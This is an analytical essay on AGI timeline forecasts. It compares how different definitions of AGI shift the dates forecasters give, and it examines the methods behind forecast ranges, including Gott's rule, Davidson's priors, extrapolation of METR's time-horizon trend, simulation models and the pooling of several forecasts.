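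Minimal AGI is a higher standard than its name suggests. It has to match typical people at everything they typically do, which makes it a form of human-equivalent AI, whereas a weak AGI can be worse than people at most tasks.

Legg's proposed test is stricter still. The system must first pass a comprehensive suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its inner workings then spend months looking for a weak point, and the system qualifies only if they find none. Most people would probably fail this second stage, since almost everyone is bad at something that others find easy. A system could therefore be as capable as a typical person some time before it passed the test.

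In 2011 Legg also gave 2028 as his median for human-level machine intelligence. He told his interviewer that "human level" was a vague term, because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. If he meant something like minimal AGI, his median has stayed the same for about 14 years, but if he meant full AGI, it is now three to six years later.

His DeepMind colleague Demis Hassabis uses only the higher bar. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He called today's systems "nowhere near" this and gave a timeline of five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036 (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

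Hassabis also gave AGI a 50% chance "within the decade", which could mean by the end of 2030 or within ten years. The first reading puts his median slightly before his own five-to-ten-year span, and the second puts it about five years later, at the far end of the span. In May, at Google's developer conference, he said AGI was possible within the next five years, but "possible" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

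### Forecasts about learning

Few people give a date specifically for the ability to learn. Readers of the ARC-AGI-3 results would most like to see Chollet's forecast. After Astra's launch, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), but the magazine doesn't report the new date or how much earlier it is. Progress at twice the expected speed would halve the remaining time only if it continued at that speed. If Astra was a single jump, the forecast should move earlier only by the time that jump saved.

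In his June 2025 essay on continual learning, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. A weak AGI could learn more slowly than that, so his date for weak AGI should be earlier.

### Work, genius and the sceptics

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already smart enough in a narrow sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but is still too easily confused and too bad at acting independently.

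Alexander also estimates the delay before AI actually does even half of knowledge-work jobs. His median is ten years, mostly because of regulation and the difficulty of introducing any new technology. A reader who agreed with all his estimates but took AGI to mean AI that *has replaced* office workers would therefore date AGI to the 2040s.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave much earlier dates at Davos. He said AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years. Both claims are about particular kinds of work, so they could come true even if AI doesn't match people at everything.

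Yann LeCun told the same gathering that training on text, or training language models at all, would never produce human-level intelligence. He gives no date for the alternative he is working on. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an anonymous forum post, predicts that AGI will be neither present nor imminent on that day. It based this partly on leading models' poor results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Newer models do well on both, so this argument no longer works, though the prediction could still come true.

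The table sorts these forecasts by what each person would accept as AGI. It includes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast and the survey of researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2023, both mentioned earlier.

| Who | Date of statement | What exactly they forecast | Median or named date | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Already here** | | | | |
| Forrester | September 2026 | "Competent" AGI, effective in one domain under close supervision | 2026 | 2026–2030, given in August 2025 without a probability |
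| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI as people will later define it | About 2026 | None |
| **Weak AGI** | | | | |
| Legg | December 2011 | Proto-AGI with learned vision, hearing, movement and language | By the end of 2019 | None |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | A system that can pass Anthony's four tests | September 2027 | 25% by 23 September 2026 |
| **Learning at human speed** | | | | |
| Chollet | September 2026 | AGI, which ARC Prize defines as acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Earlier than before, no date | None |
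| Patel | June 2025 | Learning any white-collar job as quickly as a person | 2032 | None |
| **Typical human ability, or most office work** | | | | |
| Legg | Late 2025 | Minimal AGI | 2028 | None |
| Brockman | Earlier in 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | Within "the next couple years" | None |
| Alexander | About 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 50% range: 2027–2045 |
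| **Expert ability, or all of human cognition** | | | | |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 80% range: 2018–2050 |
| Legg | Late 2025 | Full AGI | 2031–2034 | "Three to six years" after minimal AGI, without a probability |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive capabilities | 50% "within the decade" | Five to ten years, without a probability |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level research in multiple fields | By January 2028 | None |
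| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% range: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | "First general AI system" | June 2033 | 50% range: October 2028 to June 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| **Sceptics** | | | | |
| Forum post | About 2025 | AGI, not defined in detail | Not by 1 January 2030 | None |
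| LeCun | January 2026 | Human-level intelligence from language models | Never | None |

### How much of the spread is about the word?

Changing the definition of AGI changes the forecast date, even for the same forecaster. Legg puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In October 2025, the Metaculus medians were 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the "first general AI system", about five years and eight months later. The harder question includes a long adversarial Turing test and requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so some of the difference reflects robotics rather than thinking.

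The Metaculus gap is weaker evidence than Legg's because it doesn't come from one person. The two questions had roughly equal numbers of forecasters, but not necessarily the same ones. A third Metaculus question, which had only 332 forecasters, gave a median of 32.8 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to October 2027 gives July 2030, almost three years before the median for the first general AI. Medians of uncertain dates don't add up exactly, and the combined median would probably be somewhat later. Even so, a single forecaster with those numbers would need to explain why they expect superintelligence before general AI.

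Legg and Hassabis give similar dates when they use nearly the same definition. Legg's full AGI and Hassabis's AGI both include the greatest achievements of human creativity, and Legg's forecast of 2031–2034 falls inside Hassabis's 2031–2036. A newspaper that printed "AGI by 2028" next to "AGI in five to ten years" would suggest that DeepMind's founders disagree by three to eight years, when almost all of that difference comes from the definition.

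Alexander's forecast is also similar to the Metaculus crowd's. His lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 2027, 2034 and 2045, and the crowd's for the first general AI system were 2028, 2033 and 2045. But his definition is easier to meet, because it doesn't require a robot or an adversarial interview as the crowd's does. His dates would presumably be later under the crowd's definition, so the two may disagree slightly despite the similar dates.

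Alexander and Kokotajlo really do disagree about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's median is four years earlier even though his bar is higher, so a common definition would widen the gap. Alexander says he sides with the later dates of Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo on forecasts, partly because Kokotajlo's dates seem to depend on a complicated argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the discovery of better algorithms. Alexander expects computing power to become a bottleneck in about 2028.

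The survey's median of 2047 is much later than any other in the table, partly because of the survey's age. AI Impacts questioned researchers in 2023, before most of the systems discussed here existed, and their median was already 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey. The survey's far later date for full automation of labour, mentioned above, suggests that the wording of the questions also affected the answers.

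The largest disagreement about progress is between the sceptics and everyone else. In October 2025 one sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The sceptic counted a system as AGI only if it could learn from as few examples as a person does and match people's reliability and creativity. Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance that AI will equal top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

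Kokotajlo and the sceptic must disagree mostly about what AI companies will manage to build. If they agreed about that and differed only over the definition, then in at least 499 of every 500 cases where Kokotajlo's AI arrived by 2030, it would still have to fall short of the sceptic's standard in late 2032. That is very hard to believe of a machine that already equals the best human experts at nearly everything.

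The main disagreement is over whether language models can lead to AGI. Brockman says in his interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI has "definitively answered that question" and that text models will lead to AGI. Hassabis thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary, and lists learning from a few examples, continual learning and better long-term memory among the gaps. LeCun says language models can't build a "world model", which would let them predict the consequences of their actions.

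Astra is some evidence against LeCun's view, because the shorthand notes described by ARC Prize amounted to a simple model of each game. But LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, which is far messier than a grid of coloured cells. His view also implies little about timing, because Hassabis could still be right about the date if LeCun's own approach worked quickly.

The table includes the forecasts mentioned earlier as "AGI by 2028" or "AGI within ten years". Among these forecasters, those who expect current research to succeed therefore differ mostly because they define AGI differently, which typically accounts for three to six years of the difference in their dates. Definitions explain very little of the gap between them and the sceptics.

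Many of the remaining differences can't be measured because the forecasters give no usable range. Brockman, Chollet, Patel, Amodei, LeCun, the forum post, and Legg on minimal AGI give no range at all. Forrester, Hassabis, and Legg on full AGI give spans of years without a probability. Legg defines AGI more clearly in his recent forecast than he did in 2011, but he gives less information about how sure he is, because in 2011 he stated his 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

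Hassabis's remark that AGI is possible within five years doesn't give a probability, so people with very different forecasts could agree with it. If Alexander's probability is spread evenly between his 2027 and 2034 dates, he gives his own version of AGI about a 37% chance by May 2031. He could make the same remark as Hassabis, and so could someone who thought the chance was 5% or 80%.

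## How do forecasters arrive at the width of their ranges?

Scott Alexander's 50% range for AGI, 2027 to 2045, is 18 years wide. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives an 80% range only about two years wide for AI that can do a month of software work. If the forecasters were equally unsure, the 80% range would be wider. It is narrower partly because a month of software work is a more definite target than AGI. The METR researchers were also mainly estimating how fast one trend would continue, while Alexander had to allow for anything that could speed up or delay AI. A range reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the forecaster's method includes, so a narrow range can come from strong evidence or from a method that includes few of them.

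### Counting the years so far

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that his visit fell at no special point in the Wall's life, which gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of it. If he was at the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and if he was at the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. So he gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

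If something has lasted T years, Gott's rule gives it an R / (T + R) chance of ending within the next R years. In 2020 a contributor to an online thread about AI timelines applied the rule to the period without AGI. He counted from 1956, when a summer conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and assumed that AGI would arrive eventually.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Further wait, as a multiple of the time so far | Forecast from 2020 (64 years so far) | Forecast from 2026 (70 years so far) |
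|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 2023 | 2030 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 2041 | 2049 |
| 50% | 1 | 2084 | 2096 |
| 75% | 3 | 2212 | 2236 |
| 95% | 19 | 3236 | 3356 |

The median moved 12 years later in six years, because each year that passes without AGI also adds a year to the expected wait. AI went from GPT-3 to Astra in those six years, but the rule counts them only as six more years without AGI. The rule would also give the same dates for a weak AGI as for a machine that outthinks all of humanity, as long as neither existed yet.

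The rule's main assumption, that the question is asked at a random moment, is also doubtful. Gott happened to be in Berlin, but people ask about AGI now because AI is improving quickly. The contributor combined the rule with his view that, if the methods of 2020 could be scaled up to AGI, a 50% range might be 2028 to 2045.

Someone else in the thread suggested counting years of work by AI researchers instead of calendar years. If the total amount of work grows by 20% a year, it doubles in 3.8 years, so the median wait falls from 70 years to 3.8. The quartiles are 1.6 and 7.6 years, and the 90% range runs from about three months to 16 years. Changing the unit shrinks the range from more than a thousand years to 16 without any new evidence about AI.

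### Davidson's version

Davidson tried to make this kind of forecast more sensible in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He began with a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Under Laplace's rule, after N years of failure to build AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). Starting from 2020, this gives a chance of about 20% by 2036, almost exactly what Gott's rule gives.

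The trouble with Laplace's rule is that it starts at 50%. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, the scientists at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose four things:

1. The date when serious work on AGI began, usually 1956.
2. What counts as one attempt. It can be a calendar year, or a 1% increase in either the total work by researchers or the computing used for the largest AI system.
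3. The chance that the first attempt would succeed.
4. How quickly failures should lower that chance. On Davidson's preferred setting, a chance of 1 in X becomes 1 in X + n after n failures.

Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. After 64 years without success, it is 1 in 364, and the chance of success within the next 16 years is about 4%. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 9%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson chose these starting values by looking at how often other ambitious technologies had succeeded, so they depend heavily on which technologies one picks.

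Counting researchers' work or computing gives higher probabilities, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly, which would mean more attempts each year. He averaged the versions, gave 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave anywhere from 1% to 18%.

That 1–18% is a range of probabilities, not dates, and Davidson didn't say how likely each figure was to be right. His central inputs give only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, so even the lower quartile falls after that year. He was forecasting AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money, a far higher bar than weak AGI. But small changes in the definition barely affect his method's results, so a somewhat easier target would not have given a very different answer.

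Davidson deliberately left out any judgement of how close AI was to AGI. In 2022 Epoch AI listed this as a reason to think his near-term figures were too high, since the AI systems of the time were far from AGI. By late 2026, the same omission makes the figures look too low. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, whatever AI systems could do in those years.

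His conclusion that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it soon has lasted better. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%, a forecaster had to believe from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Drawing a curve

Many forecasters simply think about the dates and draw a curve that seems right. The shape they choose determines the probability of the early and late dates that they thought about least.

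A normal distribution, or bell curve, is a poor choice because it is symmetrical, while most people's ranges stretch further on the late side. One contributor to *What's a good probability distribution family*, a forum discussion, wanted a curve that grows exponentially, with 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. Another replied that a cumulative probability can't keep growing exponentially because it has to stop at 100%, and that anyone unsure of the growth rate should mix many such curves, which would make 99% by 2040 very unlikely. This seems right, since the steep rise comes from treating a guess about the growth rate as a fact.

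Forecasters often use the log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time. With this distribution, if the median wait is ten years, a wait of less than five is as likely as a wait of more than twenty. One commenter in the discussion called it a good first guess but thought it gave too little probability to very early and very late dates. The log-logistic distribution has a similar shape but gives those dates more probability.

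If a forecaster thinks AGI needs several breakthroughs, one after another, she can use an Erlang distribution. It describes the total wait for a number of events that each arrive at random. In this invented example, the average total wait is always 15 years:

| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait for each | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Width of 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 4.3 years | 10.4 years | 20.8 years | 16.5 years |
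| 3 | 5 years | 8.6 years | 13.4 years | 19.6 years | 11.0 years |
| 10 | 1.5 years | 11.6 years | 14.5 years | 17.9 years | 6.3 years |

The forecaster who needs ten breakthroughs has the narrowest range, because some will come early and others late, and the differences tend to cancel out. Her narrow range is justified only if the waits for the breakthroughs are independent. A shortage of computer chips could delay all ten at once, and then her range would be much too narrow. Dividing a problem into many steps can make a forecaster more confident without giving her more information.

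### What Legg's two numbers imply

At the end of 2011, Shane Legg gave his forecast for human-level AGI as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. The mode is the most likely date, and the mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. These two numbers determine the whole curve of a log-normal distribution.

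If 2025 and 2028 refer to the start of each year, the mode is 13 years after the end of 2011 and the mean is 16 years after it. Call the spread of the curve s. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The mean divided by the mode equals e^(1.5s²). Since 16 / 13 = 1.23, s is about 0.37.
2. The median is the mean divided by e^(s²/2), which is 14.9 years, or about the end of 2026.
3. For the quartiles, divide and multiply the median by e^(0.674s), or 1.29. This gives 11.6 and 19.2 years, so the 50% range is about 2023 to 2031.
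4. For the 90% range, divide and multiply the median by e^(1.645s), or 1.84. This gives 8.1 and 27.5 years, or about 2020 to 2039.

If Legg meant the end of each year instead, everything moves about a year later.

The mean is later than the median because very late dates pull it up. If a forecaster moved a 1% chance from 30 years away to 130 years away, her mean would rise by a year, but her median wouldn't change. Legg's curve has a mean of 2028, but it gives a chance of about 57% by the start of that year and 64% by the end, rather than 50%.

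The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, states in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that Legg has, since 2001, put the chance of human-level AGI by 2028 at 50%. That forecast doesn't fit the curve, but it matches the median he gave an interviewer in 2011.

The interview and the curve differ more in width. In the interview, Legg's 10% and 90% dates were 2018 and 2050, an 80% range of 32 years. The 80% range of his curve runs from about 2021 to 2036, only 15 years. A log-normal can also fit the interview answers fairly well, but its spread would have to be about 0.7, nearly twice the curve's, and its mean would be in the early 2030s.

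Legg probably meant his range to be as narrow as his mode and mean implied, because he had worked out a range two years earlier. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave the same mode and mean with a "90% credibility region" of 2018 to 2036. A log-normal fitted from the end of 2009 has a 90% range of about 2019 to 2040 if 5% is left over at each end. The shortest period containing 90% of the curve is about 2018 to 2037, which nearly matches what he wrote, so he probably used that period as his range.

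The interviewer's wording may therefore have caused the difference. AI Futures Project mentions that respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. If experts' dates depend on the form of the question, their ranges probably do too. A reader of Legg's forecasts from that period has no good reason to prefer the 15-year range to the 32-year one.

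### Carrying a trend forward

METR measures how long a software task an AI model can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task and times them, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. The model usually works several times faster than the person did, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean it works unattended for 16 hours.

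METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026. A natural next target is 167 hours, which METR uses as a working month. Reaching it from 16 hours takes log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings.

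How long a doubling takes depends on which models one includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. A third option is four months, or 122 days, which Daniel Kokotajlo uses for the recent trend. Counting from 8 May, the target dates are:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 122 days | Every 196 days |
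|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 1.6 | September 2026 | November 2026 | March 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | March 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | May 2027 | October 2027 | August 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by about a year when the starting point is 16 hours. Uncertainty about the starting point moves it by about 11 months when the doubling time is 122 days. Together they give a range of almost two years, from September 2026 to August 2028. The earliest date has already passed, but METR can't readily check whether a model has reached the forecast level, because it considers its current tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours.

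METR's 2025 range was also about two years wide, but centred on mid-2029. If it extended equally far in both directions, only the latest of the nine dates in the table falls inside it. The trend could still slow down, so the range may prove right. But METR had explained the narrow range by saying that growth was unlikely to be much slower than one doubling every eight months, and the measured trend has since become faster.

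Statistical error is a smaller problem than the choice of period. For models since 2023, METR puts the doubling time at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Starting from 16 hours, that interval gives dates from May to November 2027, a range of only six months. The estimate also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. METR had timed people doing only five of the 31 longest tasks, and it estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026, after publishing these doubling times, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations.

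A calculated range can leave out most of these doubts and still look precise. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It makes 10,000 random selections from the models, fits a line to each, and reports the middle 90% of the resulting dates. The paper warns that this range shows how much the models vary, not whether METR chose representative tasks. Repeating the selections would give the same range even if the tasks were unrepresentative.

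The straight line, drawn on a chart where each step up is a doubling, is also an assumption. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the alternatives it tried. METR rejected a curve that levels off because growth hadn't yet slowed and small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings. Those are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they don't show that there isn't one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds that tasks much longer than today's might get harder at a different rate, so the line could become flatter or steeper just beyond the existing measurements.

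### Does a longer task show more learning?

None of the dates in the table is a forecast of when an AI will be able to learn a wide variety of tasks. METR mainly tests AI on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a footnote to its 2025 paper, METR warns that it is forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, "not 1-month AGI", although it expects such a system might be capable in many other areas.

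The paper connects a one-month horizon with learning because a new employee takes roughly a month to settle in and start producing value. An AI with that horizon might likewise be able to pick up the background to a job. This argument is unpersuasive because METR's tasks don't require settling in. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so that a capable stranger can do them. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks. A model could reach a 167-hour horizon using what it already knew from training, then forget everything when the task ended, which is Patel's complaint about language models.

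A system could also count as a weak AGI without ever reaching the target. For example, a slow general learner might be able to learn bookkeeping, plumbing and violin repair but never manage a month-long programming project. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* questions whether human working time is the best measure of difficulty outside software, such as in physical work.

A forecaster who uses the trend to predict weak AGI therefore has to guess which horizon would be enough, and that guess can matter more than the measurements. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 122 days, it reaches a 40-hour week in October 2026, a 167-hour month in June 2027 and a 2,000-hour year in September 2028. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month would be enough to automate coding or whether it might take a horizon of 100 years. On the same trend, the horizon would reach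 100 working years in November 2030. Kokotajlo has in mind tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, so his dates would be later. A forecaster who considers only one target leaves this uncertainty out of her range.

### Building a range by simulation

AI Futures Project tries to include more of the doubts. It forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a company developing AGI. Its method has five steps:

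1. Extend METR's trend.
2. Guess the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Bend the trend. Shortages of chips, money or staff would slow it down, while AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. Each doubling might also become easier than the one before.
4. Pick a value for every uncertain quantity at random, giving likelier values a better chance, and calculate the arrival date. Repeat this many times. The date by which 10% of the runs have produced an Automated Coder is the 10% date, and so on.
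5. Adjust the results by hand for anything the model leaves out.

The table of nine dates is a crude version of the fourth step because it uses only three values for each of two quantities. A full simulation varies many more quantities, including the horizon in step two, so its range is much wider.

Forecasters can widen the range further in the last step, when they adjust a model's output by judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's simulation had a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His final 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and his adjustment to the late end added 23 of those roughly 57 years.

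Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened his range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He also tried changing the model's assumptions about how the time horizon grows. If it grew at a steady rate instead of accelerating, an Automated Coder would arrive five years later, in 2034. If it doubled steadily every four months, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2030. Random draws cover these different assumptions only if someone builds them into the model.

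These adjustments are reasonable because a simulation can't include a cause that nobody thought of, and Lifland was glad he had made a similar adjustment to his earlier model. Still, the far end of his range is mostly a guess. The forecasts also change quickly. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

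AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should narrow the range of its forecast on average, but that evidence that AI is further away than expected might widen it. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. If AI is further away, more of the remaining progress has to happen during those slow years, so the possible dates spread out.

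The way a modeller draws the random values also affects the width. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses triangular distributions, which peak at a best guess and rule out any value beyond fixed limits. It also draws its inputs independently, which lets errors cancel out as they do for the ten breakthroughs. In most of its 40 sample runs, AI does 99% of AI research by the early to mid-2030s. If the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, the range should be wider than the spread of these runs.

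An Automated Coder is also a specialist by definition. It may well be able to learn many other things, but a range for its arrival doesn't include uncertainty about whether it can. In August 2026 AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on METR's tasks by adding forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, but speedup and revenue don't measure how well AI learns either.

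### Pooling people

The last way to get a range is to combine several people's forecasts, and the width then depends on what one averages. Suppose Ana is sure weak AGI will arrive between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032, and Ben is sure it will be between the start of 2036 and the start of 2044. Each thinks all dates in their own period are equally likely.

| | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Width of 50% range |
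|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2 years |
| Ben | 2038 | 2040 | 2042 | 4 years |
| Average of their dates | mid-2033 | 2035 | mid-2036 | 3 years |
| Average of their probabilities | 2030 | Any date from 2032 to 2036 | 2040 | 10 years |

Averaging the dates gives a forecast of 2035 with a three-year range. Ana gives that range no chance, and Ben gives it about 6%. A reader who saw only the average would think they roughly agreed on the mid-2030s, the one period they both nearly rule out.

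Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement in the combined forecast. For example, Ana gives a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2030 and Ben gives 0%, so the combined chance is 25%. The combined 50% range runs from Ana's median to Ben's and is wider than either of theirs. The combined median could be any date in the gap between their periods, so a single date can't represent both forecasts.

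Statisticians measure this with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When two forecasts count equally, the combined variance is the average of the two variances plus the square of half the distance between the means. For Ana and Ben that is 3.3 + 25 = 28.3, so almost 90% of the combined variance comes from the distance between their means. If their means were the same, the combined range would be wider than Ana's but narrower than Ben's.

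Some people instead average the waiting times using the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, about the forecasts of a team called Samotsvety, includes an argument for this method based on the idea that the true wait is as likely to be double a forecaster's estimate as half of it. From the end of 2026, Ana's median wait is three years and Ben's is 13. The geometric mean is 6.2 years, which gives early 2033 instead of 2035. This method stops one person with a very distant date from dominating the result, but like any average of dates, it still hides the disagreement.

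A single forecaster can also pool several theories. In the 2020 thread, a machine-learning researcher used a Metaculus definition that he summarised as a single model that can "see, talk, act, and reason". He gave a 25% chance that existing methods would be enough, in which case AGI would arrive between 2024 and 2037. Otherwise it would need fundamental breakthroughs, which he thought were equally likely in any year of the century, and he put 15% on dates after 2100. His combined median works out at about 2054 and his upper quartile at about 2087. Had he given existing methods a 50% chance, his median would have been no later than 2037. His median therefore depended much more on how likely he thought each theory was than on the dates he gave for each.

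The people in that thread combined their curves by averaging the probabilities, giving more weight to forecasts that readers had voted up, and got a median of June 2047. The combined forecast therefore depends partly on which forecasts were popular. It also mixes people who may mean different things by AGI, so some of its width may come from differing definitions rather than uncertainty about the date.

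Not all of it is, though. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that substantial disagreement remains even when people use the same definition and information. Their review, published by the research organisation RAND, says that colleagues with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

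Such disagreement should also make each forecaster less sure. In the comments on Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman argued that if equally knowledgeable people would not agree that AGI would probably come between 2018 and 2036, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90% confident in that range. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave roughly similar dates, but admitted that they were probably not a representative group.

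Their agreement was therefore weaker support for his narrow range than it seemed. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this shared movement is stronger evidence because the methods are independent. But people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets read about the same new models and see many of the same charts. If METR's trend misleads one of them, it will probably mislead many others in the same direction, and pooling their forecasts won't widen the range.

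## How can a range be checked before the outcome is known?

Some forecasts for 2031 have faults that can be found in 2026, before anyone knows whether the forecasts will come true. A forecaster may have kept the same dates as time passed, or given two different answers to the same question. Her model's output may barely change when the data change, or her range may not allow for the model being wrong. A forecast with any of these faults needs correcting whatever AI companies do next, though it could still turn out wrong without them.

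### Does it move as time passes?

In August 2025, 1,674 people had made forecasts on Anthony's Metaculus question about weakly general AI. The crowd gave a 25% chance of a date before 9 January 2026. Its median was 19 April 2027 and its upper quartile was 5 June 2030. The question was still open on 9 January 2026.

If no such system existed by then, a quarter of the crowd's curve lay in the past. A forecaster who shared that curve and had learned nothing else should have deleted the past quarter and rescaled the other 75 points to 100. This is *conditioning on non-arrival*. If F is the original curve, the rule is:

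chance by a later date = (F(later date) − F(today)) / (1 − F(today))

Her new median is where the original curve reaches 25 + 37.5 = 62.5%, which is halfway in probability between April 2027 and June 2030. That is roughly the middle of 2028, earlier than the November 2028 that an even spread would give, because the chance per month falls over that period. Her median moves more than a year later, and her chance of arrival by 5 June 2030 falls from 75% to 67%, although she hasn't changed her mind about AI.

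The next table shows the crowd's actual forecasts. It orders them by number of forecasters because a saved copy of a web page can show a forecast much older than the date it was saved. For example, a copy of Anthony's question saved in November 2025 shows 1,523 forecasters, but the question already had 1,531 in December 2024, so the forecast in that copy must predate December 2024.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Width of 50% range |
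|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,516 | Before December 2024 | 12 Dec 2025 | 12 Nov 2027 | 22 Jun 2032 | 6.5 years |
| 1,523 | Before December 2024 | 25 Dec 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 | 30 Mar 2032 | 6.3 years |
| 1,531 | December 2024 | 29 Oct 2025 | 30 May 2027 | 30 Jan 2031 | 5.3 years |
| 1,663 | July 2025 | 28 Dec 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 4.4 years |
| 1,674 | August 2025 | 9 Jan 2026 | 19 Apr 2027 | 5 Jun 2030 | 4.4 years |
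| About 1,700 | 30 October 2025 | Not shown | 17 Oct 2027 | Not shown | Not shown |
| About 1,700 | 20 June 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | March 2032 | 5.3 years |
| About 1,800 | 26 October 2026 | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 | 3.1 years |

Metaculus's median date for weak AGI moved back by 14 months between August 2025 and June 2026, to June 2028. The passing of time alone would have moved it further. Conditioning the August 2025 curve on weak AGI not having arrived by 20 June 2026 puts the median in the first half of 2029. Forecasters had therefore become more optimistic than their August curve implied, even though their median date was later.

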